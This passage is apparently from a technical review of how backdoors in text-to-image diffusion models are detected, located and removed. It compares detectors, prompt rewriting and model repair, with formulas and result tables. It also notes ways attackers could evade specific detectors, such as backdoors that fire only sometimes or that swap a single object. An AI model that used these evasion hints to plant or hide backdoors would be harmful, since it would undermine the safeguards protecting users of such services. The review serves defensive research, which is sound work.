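SET records the mean squared difference between R_λ and the normal output R_1. The mathematics for two tokens shows why a backdoor could affect this difference. If the tokens have weights p_1 and p_2, scores a and b, and values v_1 and v_2, a small change in λ from 1 changes the output at the rate

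p_1 · p_2 · (a − b) · (v_1 − v_2)

A backdoor that changes how strongly the tokens compete, or what they contribute, changes this rate. The rate can rise or fall depending on the attack, so SET can't just flag large reactions.

Instead, it learns how the suspect model reacts to clean prompts. It measures the differences for five values of λ, several layers and the first five denoising steps. A small neural network converts these measurements into a point z. Training on 1,000 clean prompts draws their points together around a centre z_0 and fits a radius r that encloses most of them. SET flags a new prompt if

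‖z − z_0‖² > r²

The defender needs no triggered prompts. SET takes extra computing time because each value of λ requires its own run through the early steps. Five values and five steps add roughly 25 denoising steps, half as many as a normal generation uses.

SET's average AUROC over five attacks was 95.1%. The next best was 86.0%, for a later method by the T2IShield researchers that tracks how attention to the end-of-text token changes during denoising. On IBA, SET reached 92.9%, while T2IShield's covariance test scored only 5.5%. An AUROC that far below 50% means the test ranked almost all triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones.

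SET's accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores separated clean and triggered prompts fairly well, but the radius learned from clean prompts set the cutoff in the wrong place. A defender without triggered prompts can't correct this.

SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Changing the number of clean training prompts from 1,000 to 800 lowered the average AUROC from 95.1% to 61.8%, and changing it to 1,200 lowered it to 44.5%. Other choices of denoising steps gave between 14% and 68%. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* attributes the effect of extra prompts to their variety, which can enlarge the region that counts as normal. But it's hard to see why 200 more examples of normal behaviour should make a good detector worse than guessing. The training may be unstable, or the default settings may happen to suit these five attacks. Either way, a defender facing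 an unknown attack would have no way to find the right settings.

### STEDF and Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning

*STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new attack, STEBA, and a detector, STEDF. STEDF looks for backdoor effects concentrated in certain weights and for an uneven pattern across the denoising steps. The paper reports a detection rate of up to 99.8%.

Li, Liu and colleagues describe STEDF as a way to separate backdoored models from clean ones, although they also used it as a baseline for judging single prompts. Their own method, Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning, published in September 2026, learns how the suspect model normally gets from one denoising step to the next and flags prompts whose denoising departs from that pattern. It doesn't start from the traces of known attacks.

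At each step t, the method summarises the state of the generation in a list of numbers, r_t, using four measures each for the cross-attention weights, the partly finished image and the predicted noise. These include how evenly the attention is spread over the tokens and how much the image has changed since the previous step. Li, Liu and colleagues found that such changes followed much the same course over time in 1,000 clean prompts on many subjects.

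A small neural network G, trained only on clean prompts, predicts how the list will change. The prediction and its error are

r̂_(t+1) = r_t + G(r_t, t)

E_t = (1/d) · ‖r_(t+1) − r̂_(t+1)‖²

where d is the length of the list. The method averages the errors over short windows, for example of five steps, and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. Suppose that the error is 1 in ten steps and 4 in the other five, which form one window. The average over all 15 steps is 2, but the highest window average is 4. A brief disturbance is therefore easier to detect.

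Li, Liu and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees this works. Suppose G's prediction is never off by more than η for a normal transition, and the trigger adds a disturbance δ. The error is then at most η for a clean prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered one. If ‖δ‖ is more than 2η, some threshold separates the two perfectly. For example, with η = 1 and ‖δ‖ = 5, clean errors are at most 1 and triggered errors are at least 4.

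The weak point is the assumption that G is equally reliable for the states that triggered prompts produce, which were absent from its training data. Poor predictions on unfamiliar states would probably help catch triggered prompts, but they could also cause false alarms on unusual clean prompts.

The experiments on BadT2I show that the method needs all three sources of information. Accuracy was 63.5% with the attention measures alone, 59.5% with the image alone and 58.7% with the noise alone. Attention and image together gave 89.8%, and all three gave 99.0%. The choice of sampler (the procedure that removes the noise) made little difference, with accuracy between 97.7% and 99.0% across four common ones.

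For Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning, steps 16 to 30 of 50 were the most informative and the first 15 the least. NaviT2I can rely on the first step alone, probably because it compares the prompt with copies that each lack one token, so a difference shows up immediately. Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning follows a single generation, and Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger's effect has not yet fully appeared in the early steps. Their method can therefore classify a prompt only later in generation.

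Training on clean prompts alone avoids the main problem of the covariance test, but the defender has to choose prompts that don't contain the trigger without knowing what it is. If the trigger is an ordinary word such as "cool", a few of the clean prompts may contain it, which would probably do little harm. If it appears in many of them, the network might learn to treat the backdoor's effect as normal. A defender can reduce this risk by using plain prompts with few adjectives, though these will be less like what real users type.

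### Choosing the threshold

Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning sets its threshold from the scores of clean prompts that it hasn't trained on. If their mean is μ and their standard deviation is σ, it flags a prompt whose score is above

μ + m · σ

The defender chooses m. Suppose that the clean scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| m | Threshold | False alarm rate if the scores follow a normal distribution | A prompt with a score of 0.53 |
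|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 2.3% | Flagged |
| 3 | 0.40 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.13% | Let through |

For a service that receives 10,000 clean prompts a day, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 reduces false alarms from about 230 to about 13. However, the higher threshold misses triggered prompts with scores between 0.50 and 0.55.

NaviT2I uses the same rule with m = 1.2, which would falsely flag 11.5% of clean prompts if their scores were normally distributed. This probably explains why its accuracy is well below its AUROC. For instance, Zhai and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.9% but an accuracy of 91.2% on the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole picture.

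The percentages in the table are probably too optimistic for real scores, because the highest of several averages of squared errors tends to have more extreme high values than a normal distribution. It is safer to run many clean prompts and choose the threshold that only 1% of them exceed, or whatever share the service can tolerate. At about 7.4 seconds per picture, 10,000 prompts would take about 21 hours on one RTX 3090.

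### The September 2026 comparison

Li, Liu and colleagues compared five detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of five attacks, they used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts based on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users. The table shows the detectors' accuracy. UFID is a black-box detector.

| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
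| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

STEBA was the hardest attack for all five detectors. T2IShield classified 73.3% of the prompts correctly and NaviT2I 79.8%, compared with 96.8% for the new method. Even STEDF, which comes from the same paper as the attack, reached only 89.3%. The gap between NaviT2I and the new method was wider on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, where their accuracies on STEBA were 70.8% and 97.2%.

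On the other four attacks, STEDF and the new method were within about two percentage points of each other, with STEDF slightly ahead on BadT2I. An accuracy of 98.2% means 36 errors in 2,000 prompts, but it doesn't show how many were false alarms. That number matters a lot to a service where nearly all prompts are clean.

Results were worse on newer designs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 removes noise with a transformer instead of the U-Net used in earlier versions. Against the Rickrolling attack on this model, the new method's accuracy was 91.2%, with about five times as many errors as on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and NaviT2I's was 83.8%. On PixArt-α, another transformer model, the new method's accuracy was 92.3% and NaviT2I's was 85.5%.

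In their own 2025 tests, Zhai and colleagues also found that NaviT2I did worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its AUROC on Rickrolling's attribute backdoor was 82.8%, compared with 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. T2IShield requires a U-Net's attention maps, so they couldn't run it on the newer model.

### How far the comparisons agree

The researchers who ran the September 2026 comparison also developed the method that won it. GrainPS, NaviT2I and SET likewise each beat the older detectors in a paper by their own developers. The competing detectors may still have been tested fairly, but the figures for the same detector and attack differ a lot between papers. The next table compares accuracies from Zhai and colleagues' 2025 paper, from *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (April 2026) and from the September 2026 comparison. The T2IShield figures in the first two papers are for the covariance test.

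| Detector | Attack | 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Rickrolling | 86.1% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| T2IShield | BadT2I | 53.4% | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 50.8% | 49.7% | 85.3% |
| NaviT2I | Rickrolling | 91.2% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| NaviT2I | BadT2I | 91.4% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | 71.7% | 61.2% | 94.8% |

NaviT2I's results on Rickrolling and BadT2I are consistent. T2IShield's results on BadT2I range from near chance to almost perfect. EvilEdit is the most puzzling case, because both detectors did far better in September 2026 than in the two earlier papers, although all three evaluations used "beautiful cat" as the trigger. Xu and colleagues had also found that T2IShield failed on this attack, and gave a convincing reason.

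The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. The two earlier papers used captions from MS-COCO, a set of labelled photographs, while DiffusionDB contains prompts that people wrote for image generators. For their EvilEdit test, Zhai and colleagues used only captions that mentioned a cat, for both clean and triggered prompts. If the triggered prompts are all about cats and the clean ones cover many subjects, a detector can classify some prompts correctly just by reacting to the subject. Anyone repeating the test should therefore use clean prompts about cats too.

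The September 2026 paper also reports AUROC, but its AUROCs are nearly the same as its accuracies throughout, for example 80.4% and 79.8% for NaviT2I on STEBA. A detector's AUROC is usually clearly higher than its accuracy, as in NaviT2I's own paper. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, computing AUROC from the final verdicts ("flag" or "pass") instead of the scores makes it equal to accuracy. Something like this may have happened here, in which case the AUROCs don't show how well the detectors work at other thresholds.

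All five attacks in the September 2026 comparison use a fixed character, phrase or sentence as the trigger. The comparison does not include SET or the IBA attack, whose trigger is a sentence structure, so SET's 64.9% accuracy is the best result on IBA in these papers. That accuracy is too low for a service to rely on.

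## Defending with only the prompts and images in view

Someone who uses an image generator through a hosted service sees only the prompts they send and the pictures they get back, not the internal signals that white-box detectors rely on. This leaves two defenses. The user can generate extra pictures and judge from them whether the prompt contains a trigger, or rewrite every prompt before sending it, in the hope of breaking any trigger it contains.

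To compare the methods, suppose a user types "A beautiful cat lies down next to a backpack" into a service whose operator doesn't know that its model has the EvilEdit backdoor. "Beautiful cat" is the trigger, so the picture shows a zebra next to a backpack.

### UFID: pictures that stay too alike

If a trigger always produces the same picture, changing the rest of the prompt makes little difference, whereas adding even a short phrase to a clean prompt can change the picture a lot. Guan, Hu and colleagues built a detector on this difference in *UFID* (2024) and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025.

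UFID makes copies of the prompt and appends a random phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". By default it generates four extra pictures this way. CLIP's image encoder then gives an embedding e for each picture, and for M pictures the score is

Σ_(m<n) cos(e_m, e_n) / (M(M − 1))

The sum counts each pair of pictures once, but the denominator counts each pair twice, so the score is half the average similarity. In a made-up example with three pictures, similarities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 add up to 2.76, so the score is 2.76 / 6 = 0.46. Similarities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 give a score of 0.30. UFID flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

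To set the threshold, the defender generates one picture for each of about 20 clean prompts, computes each picture's average similarity to the others, and takes the highest value. These are full averages, so anyone who writes their own version has to put the score on the same scale. This threshold may be too low for a general service. The 20 pictures come from different prompts, but the pictures UFID checks all share the user's original description, which makes them more alike even when the prompt is clean. The problem was probably smaller in Guan and colleagues' tests, which used generators trained on faces or on Pokémon, where pictures from different prompts look alike anyway.

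In those tests, UFID's AUROC was 94% to 96% on VillanDiffusion, 90% to 91% on Rickrolling with a whole-image target, 87% on Rickrolling with a style target, and 81% to 82% on the personalisation backdoor. The AUROC on Rickrolling dropped below 70% when UFID used image encoders trained to classify ImageNet photographs. UFID also detects triggers in the starting noise by adding a little more noise instead of a phrase, and its AUROC there was 96% to 100%.

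Each check takes five pictures instead of one. A service with its own graphics cards can generate them in one batch, which shortens the wait, but a customer who pays per picture pays five times as much.

### Backdoors that leave the pictures varied

With the cat prompt, UFID would produce pictures such as a zebra next to a backpack with Iron Man and a zebra next to a backpack in a kitchen. A clean model would produce the same scenes with a cat instead of the zebra. The zebra pictures needn't be any more alike than the cat pictures, so the score is little help in detecting the backdoor.

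This is probably why UFID did poorly in the September 2026 comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues. Its accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 71.5% across five attacks. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it was 42.2%, which is worse than guessing.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. They argue mathematically that clean pictures vary more than triggered ones after a small disturbance, but the argument assumes that clean pictures vary more, which is not true here. On a version of BadT2I that turns motorbikes into bicycles, the scores of clean and triggered prompts were hard to tell apart. To address this, they add a second score, which is high when the prompt and picture match poorly, as measured by CLIP. With both scores, the AUROC on three versions of BadT2I was 86% to 94%.

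Other evidence suggests that the second score is less reliable than that. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a CLIP match between prompt and picture as a detector by itself. Averaged over eight backdoors, it caught 72% of triggered prompts but also flagged 43% of clean ones. A triggered picture can still match much of its prompt, as when a zebra appears next to the requested backpack.

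Guan and colleagues tried one adaptive attack on UFID, in which the trigger produced a mixture of the target and ordinary pictures. As the share of ordinary pictures rose, UFID performed worse, but the trigger also stopped producing a recognisable target. They ran this test on a small model with a noise trigger. In a text-to-image system, an attacker can avoid this trade-off by replacing a single object in the picture.

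### BlackMirror: comparing the picture with the request

BlackMirror, published in March 2026, lists what the user asked for and what the picture shows, then checks whether the differences persist when the prompt changes. It needs no training, but the defender has to run a language model and a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues used openly available models with about eight billion parameters or fewer.

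For the cat prompt, the language model lists "cat" and "backpack". The vision-language model describes the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the descriptions, say "zebra", "backpack" and "lamp". The backpack is in both lists, so BlackMirror treats it as safe. The zebra and the lamp are unexpected, and the cat is missing.

An unexpected object proves little, because generators often add things nobody asked for. BlackMirror therefore makes variations of the prompt by randomly removing safe objects, which might give "A beautiful cat lies down", and generates five new pictures. It asks the vision-language model whether each picture contains a zebra, and turns the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

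s = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

BlackMirror scores an unexpected object by averaging s over the five pictures, and a missing object by averaging 1 − s over them. The prompt's score is the highest of these averages, and BlackMirror flags the prompt if that score exceeds 0.999.

Suppose the zebra's probabilities are 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9999, 0.9997 and 0.9999. The average is 0.9998, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. The lamp appeared by chance and not because of the trigger, so its probabilities might be 0.99, 0.03, 0.98, 0.01 and 0.02, which average 0.41. The defender also learns what the backdoor does, which UFID doesn't reveal.

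The threshold is very strict. If the zebra were certain in four pictures and absent from the fifth, the average would be 0.8 and the prompt would pass. An attacker could exploit this with a backdoor that usually, but not always, works.

Two parallel checks use the same pictures, but with a yes-or-no answer instead of the 0.999 threshold. One looks for a pasted-in patch, such as a logo, and the other looks for an artistic style the user didn't request.

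### How well BlackMirror works

Li, Xu and colleagues compared BlackMirror with UFID on eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Attack | What changes | UFID: recall | UFID: false alarms | BlackMirror: recall | BlackMirror: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 83% | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| Rickrolling | Object | 100% | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| BadT2I | Object | 76% | 52% | 90% | 14% |
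| EvilEdit | Object | 67% | 38% | 86% | 10% |
| Personalisation | Object | 74% | 52% | 96% | 0% |
| BadT2I | Added patch | 84% | 60% | 96% | 16% |
| BadT2I | Style | 88% | 60% | 96% | 28% |
| Rickrolling | Style | 65% | 68% | 100% | 20% |
| Average | | 80% | 49% | 95% | 15% |

UFID raised no false alarms on VillanDiffusion, the one attack that replaces the whole picture with a fixed image. On Rickrolling's style backdoor, it flagged clean prompts slightly more often than triggered ones. BlackMirror's recall was at least as high as UFID's on every attack. BlackMirror also caught more triggered prompts than the white-box detector NaviT2I, which averaged 85% recall and 9% false alarms in the same tests, but it flagged more clean ones.

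The paper's text puts the false alarm rate on object replacement below 5%, but its table gives 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit. All these figures are rough, because the percentages seem to come from tests of about 50 prompts each. The 0% on personalisation, for example, probably means no false alarms among 27 clean prompts, so the true rate could be around 10%.

Without checking whether the differences persist, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts on average. Some false alarms remain with the check, probably because clean generators also depart from prompts in consistent ways. A model that can't draw a sextant, for example, will leave it out of every variation, and BlackMirror would count that as suspicious. The test prompts were simple captions about everyday scenes, so the long prompts that experienced users write might cause more false alarms.

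BlackMirror may also remove the trigger by accident. It treats correctly shown objects as unrelated to the backdoor, so if the trigger is the word "burger" and it adds a company's logo to an otherwise correct burger, "burger" would count as safe. Some variations would then lack the trigger and no longer show the logo. The method is also limited to objects, patches and styles. A backdoor that biases how a generator depicts people, as in one of the Rickrolling experiments, could go undetected because the object list would still contain a person.

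Each check uses five extra pictures and verifies about three differences on average. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that this can take less computation than UFID, which compares every pair of pictures. That seems unlikely, because comparing a handful of embeddings takes almost no time, while a vision-language model with seven billion parameters needs all or part of a graphics card.

### Misspelling and translating the prompt

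Rewriting avoids the extra pictures. The defender changes the wording of every prompt and never has to decide which ones contain a trigger. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tested a simple version that makes three kinds of change in turn:

- It maps look-alike characters to Latin letters.
- It swaps some words for close synonyms or translates them, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato".
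- It deletes, inserts or swaps a few letters, so that "beautiful car" becomes "beautful car".

The cat prompt might become "A beautful cat lies down next to a backpack". A clean generator can usually handle such errors, but a backdoor that depends on exact wording may not activate.

The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for two Rickrolling triggers and two personalisation triggers. For VillanDiffusion, it fell only from 99% to 28% with the trigger "latte coffee" and from 100% to 30% with "mignneko".

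Chew and colleagues explain the good results by looking at the text encoder's embeddings. Before the attack, "beautiful car" lies close to phrases such as "beautiful automobile". The personalisation backdoor moves "beautiful car" away from these neighbours and next to "chow chow", the target dog breed. The neighbours stay where they were, so replacing the trigger with one of them gives the denoising network a description of a car again.

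This explanation doesn't apply to VillanDiffusion, whose backdoor is in the denoising network. The trigger's embedding stays among its neighbours, and the network may respond to those neighbours too, as Liu and Zhang's backdoored adapters often did.

The Fréchet Inception Distance on clean prompts improved, for example from 41.4 to 31.3 in the Rickrolling model. Misspelling the prompts probably didn't make the pictures better, though. The metric compared the pictures with real faces here and doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt, so portraits with the wrong hair colour could still score well.

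### PEPPER: different words for the same picture

*PEPPER*, by several of the same researchers, found that close synonyms weren't enough against EvilEdit. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger, the prompt "a photo of a pretty neko" still produced a zebra ("neko" is Japanese for "cat"). The new wording therefore has to be further from the original in meaning but still lead to the same picture.

PEPPER gives the prompt to a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, and asks for "sensory synonyms", descriptions of things that look alike. Its example is watermelon juice for blood, an idea that came from research on getting past image generators' safety filters. It also asks the model to make the prompt slightly longer by adding small, unobtrusive details. "Latte coffee" can become a "beige beverage", and "a photo of beautiful cat" became a photograph of "an elegant feline with silky fur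 lounging gracefully on a windowsill". The backpack prompt might become a "canvas rucksack" on a "sunlit wooden floor".

The extra details are meant to weaken the trigger. If all tokens received equal attention, a one-token trigger would get 20% of it in a five-token prompt and 5% in a 20-token prompt. But a trigger can receive more than an equal share, and some triggers determine the entire image.

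The table shows the attack success rates, as judged by CLIP, with and without PEPPER. The short prompts were "a photo of" plus the trigger. The long ones were photo captions that contained the trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | Short prompts: before → after | Long prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | U+0B20 | 100% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| Rickrolling | U+0585 | 100% → 0% | 67% → 0% |
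| Personalisation | "beautiful car" | 100% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
| Personalisation | "[V]" | 100% → 1% | 21% → 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 97% → 100% | 100% → 81% |
| VillanDiffusion | "sks" | 56% → 0% | 43% → 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | "[V]" | 100% → 10% | 50% → 17% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% → 32% | 2% → 3% |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100% → 1% | 0% → 1% |

The first four rows cover backdoors on the text side, and rewriting stopped almost all of them. The other five cover backdoors in the denoising network, where results were uneven. EvilEdit hardly worked in long prompts even without a defence, which supports the idea that length weakens a trigger. But "latte coffee" worked slightly better in long prompts than in short ones, so a defender can't count on length alone.

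PEPPER's clearest failure is with the trigger "latte coffee". It rewrote one prompt containing the trigger as a request for a cup of a "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which still describes a latte. The cruder 2024 method had cut the same trigger's success rate to 28%. The two experiments used different captions and models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but misspelling a trigger may sometimes work better than paraphrasing it.

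Rewriting a prompt takes one language-model call and no extra images. A small open model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, gave similar results, so the user doesn't have to send prompts to another company.

### What rewriting does to honest prompts

PEPPER changes every prompt, while a detector affects a clean prompt only when it raises a false alarm. With long prompts, the Fréchet Inception Distance worsened by about 8 to 10 points, for example from 23.4 to 31.8 in the Rickrolling model. It often worsened more with short prompts, as with EvilEdit's "beautiful cat", where it rose from 21.6 to 50.4. *PEPPER* attributes this mostly to harmless differences in style, since "a photo of a beautiful car" can describe many different pictures.

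The published rewritings show that the subject can change too. A car became a "metallic chariot", and a stone tower became a granite pillar. In the test, the string "sks" is a meaningless trigger, but GPT-4.1 apparently interpreted it as the rifle of that name and produced a prompt for a photograph of sporting rifles on a workbench. The attack failed, but the user would still get a picture they hadn't requested.

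Rewriting a prompt would probably lose details that have no synonyms, such as a particular person, a named building or the exact wording of a sign. It can also remove the words that activate an adapter. PEPPER dropped the placeholder "[V]" from one prompt, which is right if the placeholder is a trigger but would switch off a harmless adapter that uses it.

Defending against Rickrolling doesn't require this tradeoff. Both characters in the table are non-Latin letters (one Oriya, one Armenian), so a script scan would stop them without affecting ordinary English prompts. Rewriting is more useful against triggers made of common words, but whether it works on them depends on where the backdoor is, which a customer of a hosted service usually can't find out. It also can't help if the service's own software inserts the trigger after the customer has sent the prompt.

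Combining PEPPER and UFID covers some of the gaps. When UFID checked the prompts that PEPPER had rewritten, the success rate of the "latte coffee" attack in long prompts fell from 81% to 9%, because this backdoor replaces the whole picture, which UFID detects well. *PEPPER* also reports that the combination reduced every attack's success rate to zero in short prompts. That is true when GPT-4o judges the pictures, but "beautiful cat" still succeeded 30% of the time when measured with CLIP.

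A less intrusive option would be to rewrite only the prompts that a detector flags. At BlackMirror's average false alarm rate, about 85% of clean prompts would go through unchanged, and a false alarm would lead to a paraphrase instead of a refusal. The user could also see the new wording and decide whether to accept it. But triggered prompts that the detector misses would reach the generator unchanged, and each check would still require five extra pictures.

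## Locating the trigger and removing the backdoor

When a detector flags a prompt, the operator still doesn't know which word caused the alarm. Finding that word lets the operator block it or retrain the model to ignore it. The search also gives the operator a second chance to notice a false alarm.

### Halving the prompt

After T2IShield flags a prompt by its attention maps, it uses a binary search to find the trigger. Wang and colleagues assume that any part of the prompt containing the trigger will still produce the attacker's picture. T2IShield generates a picture from the first half of the prompt and uses CLIP's image encoder to compare it with the picture from the full prompt. If the similarity is above 0.85, the search continues within that half. Otherwise it tries the second half. If neither half gives a similar picture, T2IShield treats the flag as a false alarm and clears the prompt.

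Suppose the prompt is "a latte beside an open book at sunset", with one token per word. The trigger is "latte", and the attacker's target is a fixed picture of a cat.

| Part of the prompt | Picture | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| a latte beside an | The cat | Continue in this half |
| a latte | The cat | Continue in this half |
| a | Something else | Try the other half |
| latte | The cat | One token left, so this is the trigger |

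This search took four extra pictures. Searching eight tokens takes between three and six extra pictures, depending on where the trigger is, and searching 64 tokens takes between six and twelve.

On 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts, the search had an F1 of 86.4%. DINOv2, another image encoder, gave worse results than CLIP at all five thresholds Wang and colleagues tried.

Suppose the backdoor activates only when "latte" and "sunset" both appear. The first half of the prompt contains one word and the second half contains the other, so neither half produces the cat. The search then marks the prompt as clean, overriding a correct detection.

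A trigger made of two adjacent words causes the same problem. Wang and colleagues set the search to stop at a single token, so at some point it would separate "beautiful" from "cat", and neither works alone. An operator could let the search stop at two tokens, but would have to guess the trigger's length, and the search could still split the two words.

The search also works best when the target fills the picture. With EvilEdit's zebra backdoor, half of the prompt may produce a zebra in a completely different scene, with a similarity below 0.85, so the search may miss the trigger. In a clean prompt, the search may wrongly identify "castle" as a trigger if that word accounts for most of the picture. Before acting on a result, the operator should put the suspected word into a few unrelated prompts and check whether the same unexpected content appears.

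### Replacing one word at a time

Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning, the September 2026 detector that scores how far a prompt's denoising departs from the normal course, has a different way of finding the trigger. It keeps the prompt whole and replaces one word at a time with words that mean little, such as "the", "some" or "of". If S(p) is the anomaly score of prompt p, word i gets the score

C_i = S(p) − median_v S(p with word i replaced by v)

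where v runs over the substitutes. A word counts as part of the trigger if replacing it lowers the anomaly score by more than a threshold.

Suppose the latte prompt has an anomaly score of 0.80. Replacing "latte" with three substitutes gives 0.40, 0.42 and 0.47, so the median is 0.42 and the drop is 0.38. Replacing "book" gives 0.76, 0.79 and 0.81, a drop of 0.01. Using the median limits the effect of one unusual substitute. Li, Liu and colleagues also try the substitutes on clean prompts first and discard any that change the score much on their own.

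This method works when the trigger is two separated words. If the backdoor needs both "latte" and "sunset", replacing either one disables it, so both words get a high score. The method would have trouble with a prompt that contains the trigger twice, because replacing one copy leaves the other in place.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured how often each method identified every token of the trigger in a triggered prompt.

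| Type of trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token (zero-width space) | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens ("cool car") | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character (Cyrillic о) | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence ("I like this photo.") | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

All three methods do worst on sentences. One reason may be that replacing a word sometimes hardly changes the sentence. "I like that photo." might still activate a backdoor trained on "I like this photo.", which would make "this" seem harmless. T2IShield's 73.8% on sentences is surprisingly high for a search that stops at one token, so Li, Liu and colleagues presumably ran it with a different setting.

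The new method's recovery rate for sentences was 84.3% on Stable Diffusion XL. For the Rickrolling trigger, the rate was 87.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87.1% on PixArt-α. The measure counts missed trigger words, but its definition doesn't mention harmless words that a method wrongly adds to the list.

Every replacement needs its own run of the generator, so trying five substitutes for each of eight words takes 40 runs. At the 14 seconds per picture that Wang and colleagues measured, this would take more than nine minutes, or between five and six if each run stopped at step 30 of 50. That is acceptable for investigating a flagged prompt, but too slow for a user waiting for a picture.

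### Erasing a known trigger: ReFACT and UCE

Once the operator knows the trigger, they can try to edit the model so that it treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tested two existing tools for this, ReFACT and UCE, which other researchers had built to change what a generator associates with a word, for example to remove an artist's style. ReFACT edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the cross-attention layers of the denoising network.

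Wang and colleagues tested 16 triggers, with 100 triggered prompts for each. Besides the attack success rate, they measured the CLIP similarity between the repaired model's pictures and pictures generated without the trigger. The table shows the results for five triggers and the average across all 16.

| Trigger | Attack success: before | UCE | ReFACT | Similarity: before | UCE | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
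| Cyrillic о | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| å | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| "latte" | 100% | 5% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| "coffee" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| "[trigger]" | 94% | 4% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Average of 16 | 97% | 20% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The Cyrillic о shows why a low attack success rate is a poor measure of repair. After the UCE edit, the attacker's target never appeared, but the edit had damaged the pictures, making them even less similar to the ordinary ones than before. A model that returned a grey square for every triggered prompt would also have a success rate of 0%. The user wants the picture described by the rest of the prompt, and only the similarity score measures whether the model produces it.

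Wang and colleagues suggest that UCE did badly because it is meant for meaningful words, while triggers are often meaningless characters that are harder to edit in the cross-attention layers. This fits the damaged pictures for the special characters, but it doesn't explain why UCE had no effect on the ordinary words "coffee" and "kitty".

ReFACT can also erase the normal meaning of a trigger word. Making a model ignore a Cyrillic о does no harm in an English-language service, but a model that treats "latte" as an empty prompt can no longer draw a latte. ReFACT's similarity scores stay high despite this loss because the pictures used for comparison come from prompts without the trigger. Anyone who repairs a model this way should also test prompts that use the word in its normal sense.

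With VillanDiffusion, where the backdoor is in the denoising network, ReFACT only stops that network from receiving the embedding that activates the backdoor. The backdoor itself remains, so the trigger will probably work again if someone later replaces the repaired encoder with the official one. A synonym for the trigger might also activate it, as when PEPPER's paraphrase of a latte still activated the same kind of backdoor.

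### Training the model to imitate itself

Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, retrain the denoising network instead. They assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows the trigger, but has no clean copy of the model and none of the original training data. They also assume that the trigger adds nothing to the meaning of the prompt.

Their method uses the fact that a backdoored model still works properly when the trigger is absent. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a clean prompt such as "a majestic castle on a hill". A second copy, the student, gets the same prompt with the trigger added. Training makes the student's output match the teacher's, with the loss

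(1 − α) · L_noise + α · L_attention

L_noise is the mean squared difference between the two copies' noise predictions, and L_attention is the same measure for their cross-attention maps. An α of 0.5 worked best. With α = 1, which leaves out the noise predictions, the repair removed nothing.

The teacher has no attention map for the trigger, because the trigger isn't in its prompt. Aravindan and colleagues tried three replacements: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which removes it; and the map of a random word. They tested these on two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one that adds a patch in the top left corner and one that turns the picture black-and-white. The table shows the share of 100 triggered prompts that gave a clean picture after the repair, as judged by people.

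| Repair | Patch | Black-and-white style |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure, an existing method | 20% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on the original clean pictures | 97% | 81% |
| Self-imitation without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| Self-imitation, random noise | 100% | 85% |
| Self-imitation, black image | 98% | 93% |
| Self-imitation, random word | 45% | 76% |

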